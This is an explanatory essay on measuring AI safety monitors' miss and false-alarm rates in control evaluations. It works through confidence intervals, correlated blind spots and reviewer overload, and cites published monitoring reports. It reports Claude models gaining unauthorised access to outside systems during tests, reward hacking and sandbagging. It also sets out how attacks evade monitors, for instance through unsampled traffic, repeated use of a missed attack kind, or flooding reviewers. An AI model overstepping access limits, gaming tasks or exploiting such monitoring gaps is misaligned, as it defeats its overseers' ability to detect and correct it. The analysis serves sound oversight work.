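Honest work can also cause attacks to be missed when people can read only a limited number of cases. Anthropic's filter removes 95% of what the monitor flags, and a summarising step then selects the most concerning cases for researchers. If that step passes on a fixed number each week, a week of honest but alarming infrastructure work could push an attack off the list. A change in the distribution of honest work can therefore raise the pipeline's miss rate even though it doesn't change the monitor's.

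The chance that the monitor reads an attack depends on where the attack happens. Anthropic points out that a 25% sample covers most of its common coding agents' activity, because their sessions contain many actions. If each prompt includes the session so far, an attack followed by ten more prompts has a 94% chance of appearing in at least one prompt the monitor reads (1 − 0.75¹⁰). With a 0.2% sample, the chance is 2%. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the cyber incidents that led the company to raise its rating of misalignment risk all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. An average over all traffic would have greatly overstated the coverage of those incidents.

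In April, Anthropic argued that the gaps in its monitoring coverage probably act like a fixed reduction in the detection rate, because Mythos Preview was unlikely to know about them and exploit them. That may be fair for that model, but a control evaluation that assumes a well-informed attacker can't treat gaps this way, because such an attacker would use the traffic that the monitor doesn't read.

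Companies can confuse the two kinds of rate in their own reports. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* on April 7, 2026, and amended it three days later to clarify that one red-teaming result concerned a key component of its training monitoring, not the full system. The test included reward hacks, which are ways of earning credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The component detected about 90% of them often enough to count them as a severe problem. The full system might do better if other components catch what this one misses, or worse if a later step discards some of its detections.

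### What the companies publish

Offline monitoring reviews an agent's actions after the agent has carried them out. As far as GovAI knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about their offline monitoring, and GovAI concludes that outsiders can't assess how effective either company's is overall. It makes five recommendations, which the companies' disclosures partly meet.

| GovAI's recommendation | What is public |
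|---|---|
| Report the share of outputs monitored in each type of deployment | Anthropic gives sampling rates by type of traffic; OpenAI reports about 99.9% of internal coding traffic |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | Anthropic's test of one filter, with 4 of 5 transcripts |
| Report the share of those that reviewers escalate | Anthropic gave no such figure in April |
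| Report the time between an attack and its detection | OpenAI reports a review delay of about 30 minutes |
| Make synthetic attacks similar to hypothetical real ones | Anthropic's results on seven real transcripts, for comparison |

GovAI's main criticism of Anthropic is that the company reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks survive the later filters. The test with five transcripts only partly addresses this, because it covers the filter behind one monitor and Anthropic had run no similar test on the other.

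Coverage has improved since April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, reports that the company has extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier models as agents. "Most" is still not the fraction that GovAI asks for, and safety depends on the share of possible attacks that the monitor would read.

The published figures on delay are the least informative. OpenAI's figure of 30 minutes, which Carlucci and colleagues take from the company's own account, is how quickly review normally happens, but an attack that the monitor misses may go unnoticed for months. In August 2026, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found an incident from January involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The transcripts came from evaluations, most of which Anthropic's offline monitoring did not cover in April, so the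 delay shows how long an incident can go unnoticed outside the monitor's coverage but is little evidence of how well the monitor works.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful check on it, but only for incidents that people had already found. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar asks whether anyone noticed unusual activity in the evaluation environments before July 23, and who was responsible for reviewing the network logs.

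Delay also affects attacks that the monitor catches. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an offline monitor's score may arrive after the company has already merged the code. The 5% in the running example assumes that review comes before any damage. If an attack needed an hour to do harm, and only half of the attacks the monitor caught reached a reviewer in that time, the chance of harm would be 52.5%, the same as if the monitor had read only half of the outputs.

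## How far a measured error rate can be from the true one

Suppose the 200 attacks in the running example are a random draw from those a hostile model would make, the 1,000 honest outputs are a random draw from next month's work, and the monitor and its servers don't change. The measured 5% could still differ from the true rate, because the evaluators counted a limited number of cases and may have mislabelled some of them.

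### Ten misses in 200

A monitor with a true miss rate of 5% will miss ten of 200 attacks on average, but in a particular test it might miss six or fifteen. Evaluators know the count and have to estimate the rate from it. C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published a standard method for this in 1934. If a monitor misses ten of 200 attacks, their method gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.4% to 9.0%. A monitor with a true miss rate of 9.0% would miss ten or fewer attacks in 2.5% of tests, and one with a true rate of 2.4% would miss ten or more in 2.5% of tests. Evaluators who use this method will get an interval that contains the true rate at least 95% of the time.

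The same method gives intervals for other counts that have come up so far.

| What the evaluators counted | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 misses in 200 attacks | 5% | 2.4% to 9.0% |
| 40 misses in 800 attacks | 5% | 3.6% to 6.7% |
| 8 misses in 100 attacks of kind B | 8% | 3.5% to 15.2% |
| 8 misses in 40 subtle attacks | 20% | 9.1% to 35.6% |
| 2 misses in Anthropic's 7 real transcripts | 29% | 3.7% to 71.0% |
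| 1 transcript in 5 discarded by Anthropic's filter | 20% | 0.5% to 71.6% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many attacks. Evaluators most need a precise estimate for the kind of attack that the monitor misses most often, but that estimate comes from only part of the sample. With 200 attacks, the company can estimate the monitor's overall miss rate to within a few percentage points, but the miss rate for subtle attacks could be anywhere from 10% to 35%.

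### No misses at all

A monitor that catches all 200 attacks has a measured miss rate of zero, but its true rate could be higher. If the true rate is p, the chance of no misses in n attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluators can look for the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For small p the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. No misses in 200 attacks therefore supports the claim that the miss rate is below 1.5%, with 95% confidence, and nothing stronger. (The intervals in the table allow 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one end. By that stricter standard the limit is 1.8%.)

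CeSIA's sample target was a probability below 0.1%. To support a miss rate that low, the red team would need to run about 3,000 attacks without the monitor missing any. If the monitor missed one, the red team would need about 4,700 attacks in total.

A monitor that meets the target would often fail this test. One with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the permitted figure, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 attacks without a miss. A monitor would need a true miss rate of about 0.02% to have an even chance of passing. To demonstrate a very low miss rate, a developer needs either a monitor with a miss rate several times lower than the target or a much larger test.

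Published tests of monitors can be far smaller than this. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's tests of whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. For some of these tests, they withhold a result if it rests on fewer than three cases of the misbehaviour. This minimum is sensible but low, because a monitor that caught all three cases could still have a miss rate of up to 63%.

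### Near-copies of one attack

All these calculations treat each attack as an independent trial. But red teams often think of one method and then vary the file names, the wording or the part of the software it affects. If the monitor doesn't recognize the method, it will probably miss every variation.

Suppose the 200 attacks consist of 20 methods with ten variations each, and all ten misses are variations of the same method. The measured rate is still 5%, but the evaluators have in effect observed one miss in 20 trials, which gives a 95% interval of 0.1% to 24.9%.

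In practice the variations are usually similar without sharing exactly the same fate. Survey statisticians, who have the same problem when they interview several people in one household, use a formula for the effective number of trials:

*effective number* = n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of attacks, k is the number in each family, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the outcomes of two attacks from the same family. With families of ten, 200 attacks give as precise an estimate of the error rate as 200 independent attacks if ρ is 0, about 105 if it is 0.1, about 36 if it is 0.5, and 20 if it is 1.

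Evaluators can estimate ρ from where the misses fall. Ten misses spread over ten families suggest that ρ is low. If there are no misses, evaluators can't estimate ρ, which is when they would most want to use the rule of three. With 20 methods and no misses, the cautious limit is about 14%, not 1.5%.

A language model could write 3,000 variations of one attack in an afternoon, so a large number of attacks doesn't by itself show that the measured error rate is close to the true one. The evaluators should report how many distinct methods the red team used and how many attacks it made with each. Running the monitor several times on the same attack doesn't add independent trials either.

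### Error in the threshold

The company set its threshold at the tenth-highest of 1,000 honest scores, intending to flag 1% of honest outputs. A different sample would have given a different threshold, so the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%, again with 95% confidence. This range doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed, as long as few are tied. If the monitor gives only whole-number scores from 0 to 10, dozens of outputs may share the tenth-highest score, and the company would flag all of them.

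On 10,000 outputs a day, the range corresponds to about 50 to 170 flags. At the low end, the threshold is higher than it needs to be, so the monitor misses attacks that the reviewers would have had time to check. At the high end, the reviewers can't read every flagged output. If they read 100 of the 170 at random, a flagged attack has a 59% chance of being among them, and the escape probability rises from 5% to 44%.

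This error is easy to find. After a week the company will have counted flags on 70,000 outputs, so it will know the false-alarm rate much more precisely than it could from the test. It can then move the threshold and recount the misses among the 200 attacks.

The company could also start with a larger sample. Setting the threshold at the hundredth-highest score from a full day's 10,000 outputs would give a true false-alarm rate between about 0.8% and 1.2%. But somebody would have to make sure that those outputs were honest, which takes far more work than collecting them.

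Evaluators create a different error when they use the same attacks to choose a monitor's settings and to measure its miss rate. Suppose the company tests ten prompts on 200 new attacks each and keeps the prompt with the fewest misses. If all ten have a true miss rate of 5%, the winner will miss five or six attacks on average, for a measured rate of 2.8%. The winner's advantage comes from luck, so it will disappear in use. The company can avoid the error by measuring the winner's miss rate on attacks that weren't used to choose it.

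### Wrong labels

So far, we have assumed that every output in the attack sample is a real attack and every output in the honest sample is harmless, but evaluators can get either label wrong.

The red team knows what it meant to do, but an attack may not work. A change intended to open a security hole may contain a bug that keeps the hole shut, and a monitor that lets the change through has arguably made no mistake. Write w for the share of supposed attacks that are harmless, g for the share of these that the monitor passes, and m for its miss rate on real attacks. Then

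*measured miss rate* = (1 − w) × m + w × g

If a monitor flags 190 of 200 supposed attacks and passes the other ten, its measured miss rate is 5%. If those ten were harmless and the other 190 were real, its true miss rate is zero. Harmless items among the attacks raise the measured rate whenever the monitor passes them more often than it passes real attacks, as it usually does. They can also lower the measured rate, because a clumsy attack may both fail and look alarming. If the ten passed attacks were real but 40 of the flagged ones could never have caused harm, the monitor missed ten of 160 real attacks, and its true miss rate is 6.25%.

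Small labelling errors can greatly distort the measured miss rate when the true rate is low. Suppose the monitor misses 0.1% of real attacks, but 1% of the samples labelled as attacks are harmless and the monitor passes nearly all of them. The evaluators will measure a miss rate of about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and adding more attacks to the sample will not correct this.

Guan and colleagues found an error of this kind in one of their own tests of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). They ran the model on each problem 30 times normally and 30 times with an intervention meant to bring out sandbagging. They then scored the monitor only on the problems where sandbagging was more common with the intervention. But if the intervention does nothing, chance alone will make sandbagging look more common with it on about half of the problems.

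Late in a training run, when the intervention was having almost no effect, the monitor seemed to be getting worse at detecting sandbagging, partly because many of the cases counted as misses involved no sandbagging. In those cases the model had just got the answer wrong, and often its answer was not the wrong one that the intervention had hinted at.

A stricter filter on the same data would have introduced a different error, because any problem with no true effect that passed it would have done so through unusual luck, with a measured effect much too large. Guan and colleagues therefore split the runs at random. They use 60% to decide whether a problem qualifies, requiring an effect of more than 1.96 times its standard error (a measure of how much the estimate varies by chance), and score the monitor on the remaining 40%. Fewer than 10% of the problems qualified from about step 600 of the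 training run onwards. That was below the team's minimum for reporting, so this method gives no result for those steps instead of the apparent decline.

Errors in the honest sample mainly affect the false-alarm rate. Suppose five of the company's 1,000 "honest" outputs contain misbehaviour that nobody noticed, and the monitor gives all five very high scores. Ten outputs reach the threshold, but only five are false alarms, so the true false-alarm rate is 0.5% instead of 1%. The evaluators have set the threshold too high. Their measured miss rate is correct for that threshold, but a lower one might have caught more attacks without overloading the reviewers. If the monitor instead gives the five outputs low scores, the false-alarm rate hardly changes, and the evaluators overlook five real misses.

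Rechecking the labels helps, but evaluators will be tempted to recheck only the ten misses, because that takes an hour and rechecking the 190 catches takes days. Doing so can make the measured miss rate too low. If they discard four of the misses as harmless, the miss rate falls to 6/196, or 3.1%. If they also discarded the 40 harmless attacks among the catches, it would be 6/156, or 3.8%. They should therefore check a random sample of the catches as well. Leaving the checking to AI models is risky, since two AI judges approved the faulty early version of Xu's benchmark.

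### Misses that nobody looks for

A company that wants to confirm the measured 5% error rate in daily use has no list of attacks to check against. Its reviewers read only what the monitor flags, so they see false alarms and the attacks it caught, but not the attacks it missed.

Doctors who take tissue samples mainly from patients who test positive have the same problem, now called verification bias. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. Researchers calculate the disease rate among examined patients, separately for positive and negative test results, and apply each rate to everyone with that result. This works if, among patients with the same test result, doctors' choice of whom to examine is unrelated to who is ill after adjusting for recorded differences. A company can meet this condition by choosing at random which cases to check.

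Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 outputs and flags 1,000. Reviewers check all 1,000 and find 19 harmful ones. They also check a random 5% of the outputs the monitor passed and find one more harmful one.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Outputs checked | 1,000 | 4,950 |
| Harmful outputs found | 19 | 1 |
| Estimated harmful outputs in total | 19 | 20 |

The company randomly checked only one in twenty of the outputs the monitor passed, so the single miss it found implies about 20 in total. Adding the 19 harmful outputs the monitor caught gives an estimated miss rate of 20/39, or 51%. If the company had counted the miss as one among the 20 harmful outputs it found, it would have got 5%, which matches the test and would seem to confirm it. Without the random check, it would have found no misses and might have thought the monitor perfect.

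With only one miss found, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 3% to 85%, even if the 19 catches are treated as exact. For this batch, the company can rule out anything below 5%, since it has already found one miss. If the random check had found nothing, the rule of three would still have given an upper limit of about 60 harmful outputs among those that passed, and a miss rate of about three-quarters. A random check of this size can show that a monitor is much worse than its test result, but confirming a rate as low as 5% would take many more cases.

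Concentrating on outputs that scored just below the threshold, where missed attacks are more likely, would probably find more of them. But it would do little to lower the upper limit on the number of missed attacks, because most outputs have low scores and even a tiny proportion of attacks among them would add up. Suppose the company checked all 1,000 outputs just below the threshold and a random 4,000 of the other 98,000. If it found nothing among the 4,000, there could still be more than 70 harmful outputs among the 98,000.

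The company in the running example would also have to check 495 passed outputs a day, but its reviewers can read only 100 outputs a day in total. It could use a second AI model, but that model will also miss some harmful outputs. If it recognises only half of the harmful outputs it reads, finding one implies 40 misses instead of 20, and a miss rate of 68%. The estimate also leaves out attacks that neither model can recognise.

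OpenAI has adopted a check of this kind. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a layered monitoring system whose first layer is a set of small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes this first screen to an AI reviewer. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the company does this because it is still assessing whether the screen can detect unknown kinds of misalignment. All activity from training runs of OpenAI's most advanced models and from internal use of its coding agent, Codex, skips the first screen and goes straight to the reviewer.

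A random check is much more useful for measuring the monitor's miss rate than for stopping attacks. If the monitor misses 5% of attacks and a perfect reviewer then reads a random 5% of what it passed, the probability that an attack escapes falls only to 4.75%. But if the untrusted model never misbehaves, the check will find no attacks, however poor the monitor is, and only the red team's attacks can reveal the miss rate.

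### Using the upper end of the interval

The evaluators have to choose whether the safety estimate uses the measured 5% or the upper end of its interval, 9.0%.

Reporting the measured miss rate gives developers a reason to run small tests. A monitor with a true miss rate of 5% has a 36% chance of catching 20 attacks out of 20. A developer that used the measured rate would then report an escape probability of zero, and a larger test could only raise that figure. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the same result is 16.8%. If the developer has to report this number instead, the uncertainty counts against it, and it can bring the number down by testing more. Using the upper end also fits the purpose of a control evaluation, because it would be odd to combine the worst attacks a red team can find with a miss rate that is about as likely to be too low as too high.

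However, 9.0% is a poor estimate of the chance that an attack will get through. If the evaluators had thought every miss rate equally likely before the test, Bayes' rule would give an average miss rate of 11/202, or 5.4%, after it. A company deciding how much to spend on a better monitor should use a figure like this, because using 9.0% would mean paying to remove risk that probably isn't there.

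Comparing monitors by the upper ends of their confidence intervals can also be misleading. Suppose one monitor missed ten of 200 attacks and another missed one of 40. The second has the lower measured miss rate, 2.5% compared with 5%, but its upper end is higher, 13.2% compared with 9.0%. A company that went by the upper ends would reject the second monitor because it was tested on fewer attacks. The company would do better to run both monitors on the same attacks.

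Using the upper end of each confidence interval becomes more pessimistic when evaluators combine several rates. For example, suppose a pipeline has a monitor, a filter and a reviewer, an attack escapes if any of them misses it, and each missed ten of 200 attacks in its own test. The measured rates give an escape probability of 14.3%. The three upper ends together give 24.6%, but all three true rates are very unlikely to be that high. If the evaluators instead sent 200 attacks through the whole pipeline and 29 escaped, the measured rate would be almost the same, 14.5%, but the upper end would be about 20%.

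Dividing the attacks into kinds has a similar effect. Suppose a red team tries ten attacks of each of 20 kinds and the monitor catches all 200. The upper end of the interval for the miss rate is 31% for each kind separately and 1.8% for all the attacks together. Since a hostile model could use only the kind most likely to succeed, 1.8% is too low. But red teams should try many kinds of attack, and a rule that gives 31% to a monitor that caught every attack penalises them for doing so. The remedy is a second round of testing, with many more attacks of the few kinds that least often received the highest suspicion scores.

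On balance, the upper end of the estimated range is better to use when a developer has to show that a risk is below some limit, as long as the evaluators calculate it once for the whole pipeline. The measured rate or the Bayesian average is more useful for choosing between monitors or deciding what to spend. In either case, the developer should publish the counts, because a reader who knows that the monitor missed 10 of 200 attacks, made with 20 methods, can calculate the other figures.

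However, the interval accounts only for chance in which attacks were sampled, so its upper end of 9.0% is not a worst case. If 40 of the 200 attacks were harmless and the monitor flagged them all, the correct count would be 10 misses in 160, and the upper end would be over 11%.

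## What a wrong error rate does to the safety estimate

The company in the running example measured a miss rate of 5%. Chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 2.4% to 9.0%, and the true rate could be well outside that range if the test attacks were unrepresentative. How much this uncertainty affects the safety estimate depends on what an attacker has to do to cause harm.

If one undetected attack is enough for an escape, and reviewers recognise every attack they read, the probability of escape is proportional to the monitor's miss rate. A true miss rate of 15%, rather than the 5% the company estimated, makes escape three times as likely as the company thinks. If reviewers instead fail to recognise one flagged attack in ten, the escape probability rises from 14.5% to 23.5%. This is less than double because some of the risk comes from reviewers' mistakes rather than the monitor's.

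The probability of harm is more sensitive to the miss rate when the harm takes several undetected steps. Suppose an attacker needs three steps, the monitor could catch any of them, and one catch ends the attempt. If the monitor misses each step independently with probability m, the escape probability is m³. That is 0.0125% at a miss rate of 5% and 0.34% at 15%, so tripling the miss rate makes escape 27 times as likely. The range of miss rates that chance allows, 2.4% to 9.0%, gives escape probabilities from 0.0014% to 0.073%, a roughly fiftyfold difference. Multiplying several miss rates together gives a reassuringly small estimate, but the developer knows that estimate much less accurately than it knows the miss rate.

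An error in the miss rate matters less when the estimated risk is already high. If the company let the model continue each time it was caught, and one success in 20 independent attempts were enough to cause harm, the chance of harm would be 64% at a miss rate of 5% and 96% at 15%.

### Two monitors with the same 5%

The calculation for three steps assumed that the monitor's misses are independent. The measured 5% doesn't show whether they are. Compare two monitors:

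- The first misses any attack with a 5% chance, whatever its kind.
- The second always misses 5% of the kinds of attack and always catches the rest.

Both monitors would miss about 5% of attacks in a test with one attack of each kind. But if an attacker who doesn't know the monitor's weaknesses picks a kind at random and uses it three times, all three attempts get past the first monitor with probability 0.05³, or 0.0125%, because it misses each attempt independently. They get past the second with probability 5%, which is 400 times higher, because if the first attempt escapes, so do the others.

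Real monitors fall somewhere between these two. Write M for the monitor's miss rate on a randomly chosen kind, and E for the average over all kinds, so that E[M] is the overall miss rate m. The chance that n attempts of the same kind all escape is E[Mⁿ], and

mⁿ ≤ E[Mⁿ] ≤ m

The lower limit follows from Jensen's inequality. Raising M to a power gives extra weight to the kinds that the monitor misses most, so variation between kinds can only raise the average. The upper limit holds because multiplying a probability by itself never makes it larger. A measured miss rate of 5% is therefore compatible with anything from a 0.0125% to a 5% chance that the monitor misses all three attempts.

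Moderate variation in the miss rate between kinds of attack causes a moderate error in the safety estimate. Suppose the monitor misses 2% of attacks of kind A and 8% of kind B. If an attacker picks one kind at random and makes three attempts, all three escape with probability 0.026%, about twice the 0.0125% expected from independent misses at the average rate of 5%. An attacker who knew to choose kind B would succeed 0.051% of the time. Against the monitor that always misses certain kinds, an attacker who knew which ones would always succeed.

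Evaluators can measure part of this by running the monitor twice on the same attacks. In the earlier example, the monitor missed ten of 200 attacks in each run, and six of them were missed both times. An attacker who submitted the same attack twice would therefore get both past the monitor about 3% of the time, twelve times the 0.25% expected if the misses were independent. This test covers only exact repeats. For attempts that share a method but differ in detail, evaluators would need to run several variations of each method and count how often the monitor misses them together.

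Systematic misses can be better for the developer. Suppose an attacker makes 20 attempts of the same kind, one success is enough to cause harm, and the developer never withdraws the model. The first monitor lets at least one attempt through 64% of the time, while the second, whose misses are systematic, does so only 5% of the time. The developer should prefer the first monitor if harm requires every attempt to escape, or if one catch stops further attempts. It might prefer the second if a single escape is enough and catches have no consequences, provided that the attacker can't find out which kinds get through.

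### A second check with the same blind spots

Adding a second monitor raises the same problem. If two checks each miss 5% of attacks, it is tempting to multiply and report 0.25%. The correct formula has an extra term:

*P(both miss)* = m₁ × m₂ + Cov(M₁, M₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the overall miss rates of the two checks, and M₁ and M₂ are their miss rates on a randomly chosen kind of attack. The formula assumes that the checks' errors are independent within each kind. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two miss rates tend to be high on the same kinds of attack, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low.

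This result comes from research on software reliability. Some safety-critical systems run two programs written by separate teams, in the hope that they won't both fail on the same input. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 that such programs will tend to fail together even if the teams never speak to each other, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Their model assumes that both teams find the same inputs difficult, so the extra term is a variance and can't be negative. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods. The extra term then becomes a covariance, which can be negative because inputs that are hard with one method may be easy with another. When it is negative, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

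Suppose the first monitor misses 2% of kind A and 8% of kind B, and the company is choosing among three candidates for the second monitor, each with an overall miss rate of 5%.

| Second monitor's miss rates (A, B) | Both miss, kind chosen at random | Both miss, kind that suits the attacker best |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, 8% | 0.34% | 0.64% |
| 5%, 5% | 0.25% | 0.40% |
| 8%, 2% | 0.16% | 0.16% |

The choice of second monitor matters most when the attacker is well informed. A monitor that complements the first is then four times as good as one that shares the first's weakness, even though the two would score the same if tested separately.

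Evaluators can tell these monitors apart only by sending the same attacks through both checks and counting the joint misses. With 200 attacks, they would expect fewer than one joint miss in any row of the random-choice column, so they couldn't distinguish the rows this way. They could detect a severe shared weakness, such as one that makes both monitors miss the same five attacks. Without this data, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 5% given the two individual miss rates, so a cautious developer can't claim that the second check reduces the risk.

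### Would repeated attempts give a model away?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes an argument that depends on whether misses are independent. Its Claim 5.1 is that catastrophic harm from reversible threats in the company's internal use of its models "is likely to be mitigated". The claim excludes diffuse sandbagging, in which a model holds back effort across a great deal of work.

The argument has four steps. A misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of these would happen where a monitor could read them, the monitor would probably detect at least one, and the company would then probably prevent the harm. If each step had a 90% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, there would be a 66% chance that all four hold. At 80% per step, that chance would fall to 41%.

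When the monitor reads a random sample of traffic, repeated attempts make a flag much more likely. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a security blog's commentary on that report, lists sampling rates of 25%, 5%, 0.2% and 0.02% for different types of internal traffic, and one type that the monitor reads in full. Suppose the monitor flags 95% of the attempts it reads, and each attempt leaves evidence in a single item of traffic. The chance of at least one flag is then as follows.

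| Share of traffic sampled | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 93% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 39% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 1.9% | 17% | 85% |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 17% |

Long sessions would raise the lower figures, because the same evidence may appear in several items. But the table also assumes that the monitor's misses are independent. If the monitor always misses the same 5% of kinds of attempt and the model keeps using one kind, the chance of a flag can't exceed 95%, however many attempts the model makes, though that still fits the word "likely". With full coverage and independent misses, the chance that ten attempts all go unflagged would be about one in ten trillion, a figure that shouldn't be used in a safety estimate.

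A gap that covers every attempt threatens the argument more than an occasional miss does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents that included several such gaps. In these incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations, and a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet when they were supposed to be in a simulation. Anthropic found the incidents only by searching old transcripts, and the Office of Rep. Casar points out that it began the search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, overlooked the set that contained the fourth case.

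The four incidents shared a cause, so they are closer to one trial than to four. If they had been independent, each with a 50% chance of prompt detection, all four would have escaped it only 6% of the time. The incidents are also better evidence about the argument's second step than its third, because the offline monitoring didn't cover most evaluations at the time.

In another case, one fault disabled two safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the log of what they would have flagged, so reviewers had no record that could have alerted them. Anthropic later ran another classifier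 over the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of concerning misuse. But the blocking classifiers' miss rate on this traffic was 100% for eleven months, whatever it had been in testing. Anthropic has since said it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, which should remove one cause of such gaps.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi raises a different doubt about Claim 5.1. Anthropic already detects and tolerates some misaligned behaviour, and thezvi questions whether dangerous misbehaviour would look any different. If it didn't, the monitor could flag every attempt and the reviewers could dismiss every one for the same reason. Repetition wouldn't help, because the reviewers would make the same mistake each time, just as a monitor with a blind spot would.

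Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the company's internal version of the report. The review therefore doesn't independently measure how often the monitors miss attempts or whether those misses are correlated. I think the claim is plausible as worded, for threats that require many attempts in different places. It would be much stronger if Anthropic published how often its monitors miss several variations of the same attack.

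### When the reviewers can't keep up

An error in the false-alarm rate looks harmless at first, since a false alarm only wastes a reviewer's time. But the company's reviewers can read only 100 flagged outputs a day. If a change in the workload brings the monitor's flags to 300 a day, and the reviewers choose 100 at random, a flagged attack has a one in three chance of reaching them. Write B for the number they can read and F for the number of flags. When F is larger than B,

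*escape probability* = 1 − (1 − m) × B/F

With 300 flags, the escape probability is 1 − 0.95/3, or 68%, instead of 5%. Tripling the miss rate would have raised it only to 15%, so for this company underestimating false alarms is more dangerous than underestimating misses.

Even a small excess of flags raises the escape probability, which is 13.6% at 110 flags a day, a tenth more than planned. Errors in the other direction don't compensate, because reviewers catch no more attacks with 90 flags a day than with 100. The company therefore has a reason to set the threshold so that it expects about 80 flags. The monitor would miss somewhat more attacks at that threshold, but the false-alarm rate could rise by a quarter before reviewers had to leave any flags unread.

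Reviewers can do much better than choosing at random if they read the highest-scoring outputs first. Reading the top 100 of 300 has the same effect as raising the threshold until the monitor flags only 100. If 170 of the red team's 200 attacks score above that new threshold, the escape probability is 15%.

This works only if the flagged outputs have different scores. Suppose the monitor gives whole-number scores and, of the 300 flagged outputs, 60 score 10 and 240 score 9. The reviewers read all of the 10s and a random 40 of the 9s. If 120 of the 200 attacks score 10 and 70 score 9, the reviewers will read about 132 of the attacks on average, so the escape probability is 34%.

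These figures assume that reviewers recognise every attack they read. The last column below assumes that they fail to recognise one in ten.

| Which of the 300 flagged outputs the reviewers read | Escape probability, perfect reviewers | Escape probability, one in ten unrecognised |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 68% | 72% |
| Top 100, whole-number scores | 34% | 41% |
| Top 100, finely graded scores | 15% | 24% |

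The reviewers might instead try to read all 300 in the time they used to spend on 100. If they overlooked 40% of the attacks because they were rushing, the escape probability would be 43%. That would be lower than if they carefully read a random 100, but higher than if they carefully read the top 100 and the scores were finely graded.

If one kind of honest work, such as infrastructure changes, fills the top of the ranking every day, an attack in an ordinary edit may never reach a reviewer. The company could reserve part of the reviewers' time for each kind of work. Reviewers would then catch fewer infrastructure attacks, but no kind of work would go entirely unread.

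Reviewers can also mistake honest work for an attack. If they do so for 1% of false alarms, a company with 100 false alarms a day will wrongly confirm about one attack a day. It could hardly withdraw the model each time, so it would have to investigate further before acting, and the investigation might take too long or dismiss a real attack. The assumption that the company withdraws the model at the first catch therefore depends on reviewers rarely making this mistake.

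### From flags to the amount of misbehaviour

Suppose the monitor flags 200 outputs one day, 2% of the total instead of the usual 1%. To judge the overall risk, the developer needs to know whether the monitored model has started to misbehave or the monitor is raising more false alarms. A control evaluation doesn't address this question.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. Write π for the true share of outputs that contain misbehaviour, f for the false-alarm rate, and F now for the share of outputs flagged. The monitor flags a share 1 − m of the misbehaving outputs and a share f of the others, so

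F = π × (1 − m) + (1 − π) × f

Solving for π gives

π = (F − f) / (1 − m − f)

The literature usually states this in terms of sensitivity (1 − m) and specificity (1 − f). With 2% flagged, a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, the estimate is 0.01/0.94, or 1.06%. With a specificity of 98%, the estimate is zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag. With 97%, the formula gives a negative share, so either at least one input is wrong or the number of flags was low by chance.

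Sensitivity makes much less difference here. Lowering it from 95% to 85% with specificity at 99% raises the estimate only from 1.06% to 1.19%. When misbehaviour is rare, nearly all outputs are honest, so a small rise in the false-alarm rate adds as many flags as a large rise in misbehaviour.

The company can also check whether the flagged outputs really contain misbehaviour. If 1.06% of all outputs do, about half of the 200 flags are real, and a perfect reviewer who read ten of them at random would have only about a one in a thousand chance of finding nothing. After reviewing a larger sample, the company could estimate the share of all outputs that are both flagged and truly misbehaving, about 1.01%, and divide it by the sensitivity to estimate the total misbehaviour rate. False alarms would no longer affect the estimate, but the miss rate would still affect it fully. With a sensitivity of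 22% instead of 95%, the same confirmed flags would imply that 4.6% of outputs contain misbehaviour.

### A judge that caught about one defect in five

The 22% comes from *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), which tested the AI judge attached to a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for brands in South-East Asia. The test conversations, or rounds, had five to nine customer turns each. Human reviewers read them in full, along with the agent's tool use, and recorded problems that recurred. In one batch they confirmed nine such patterns, and the system's automated check had caught two of them. With only nine patterns, the 95% interval runs from 6.3% to 54.7%. Pooling several batches gives about 18%, hence the title, although the batches didn't all count the same thing.

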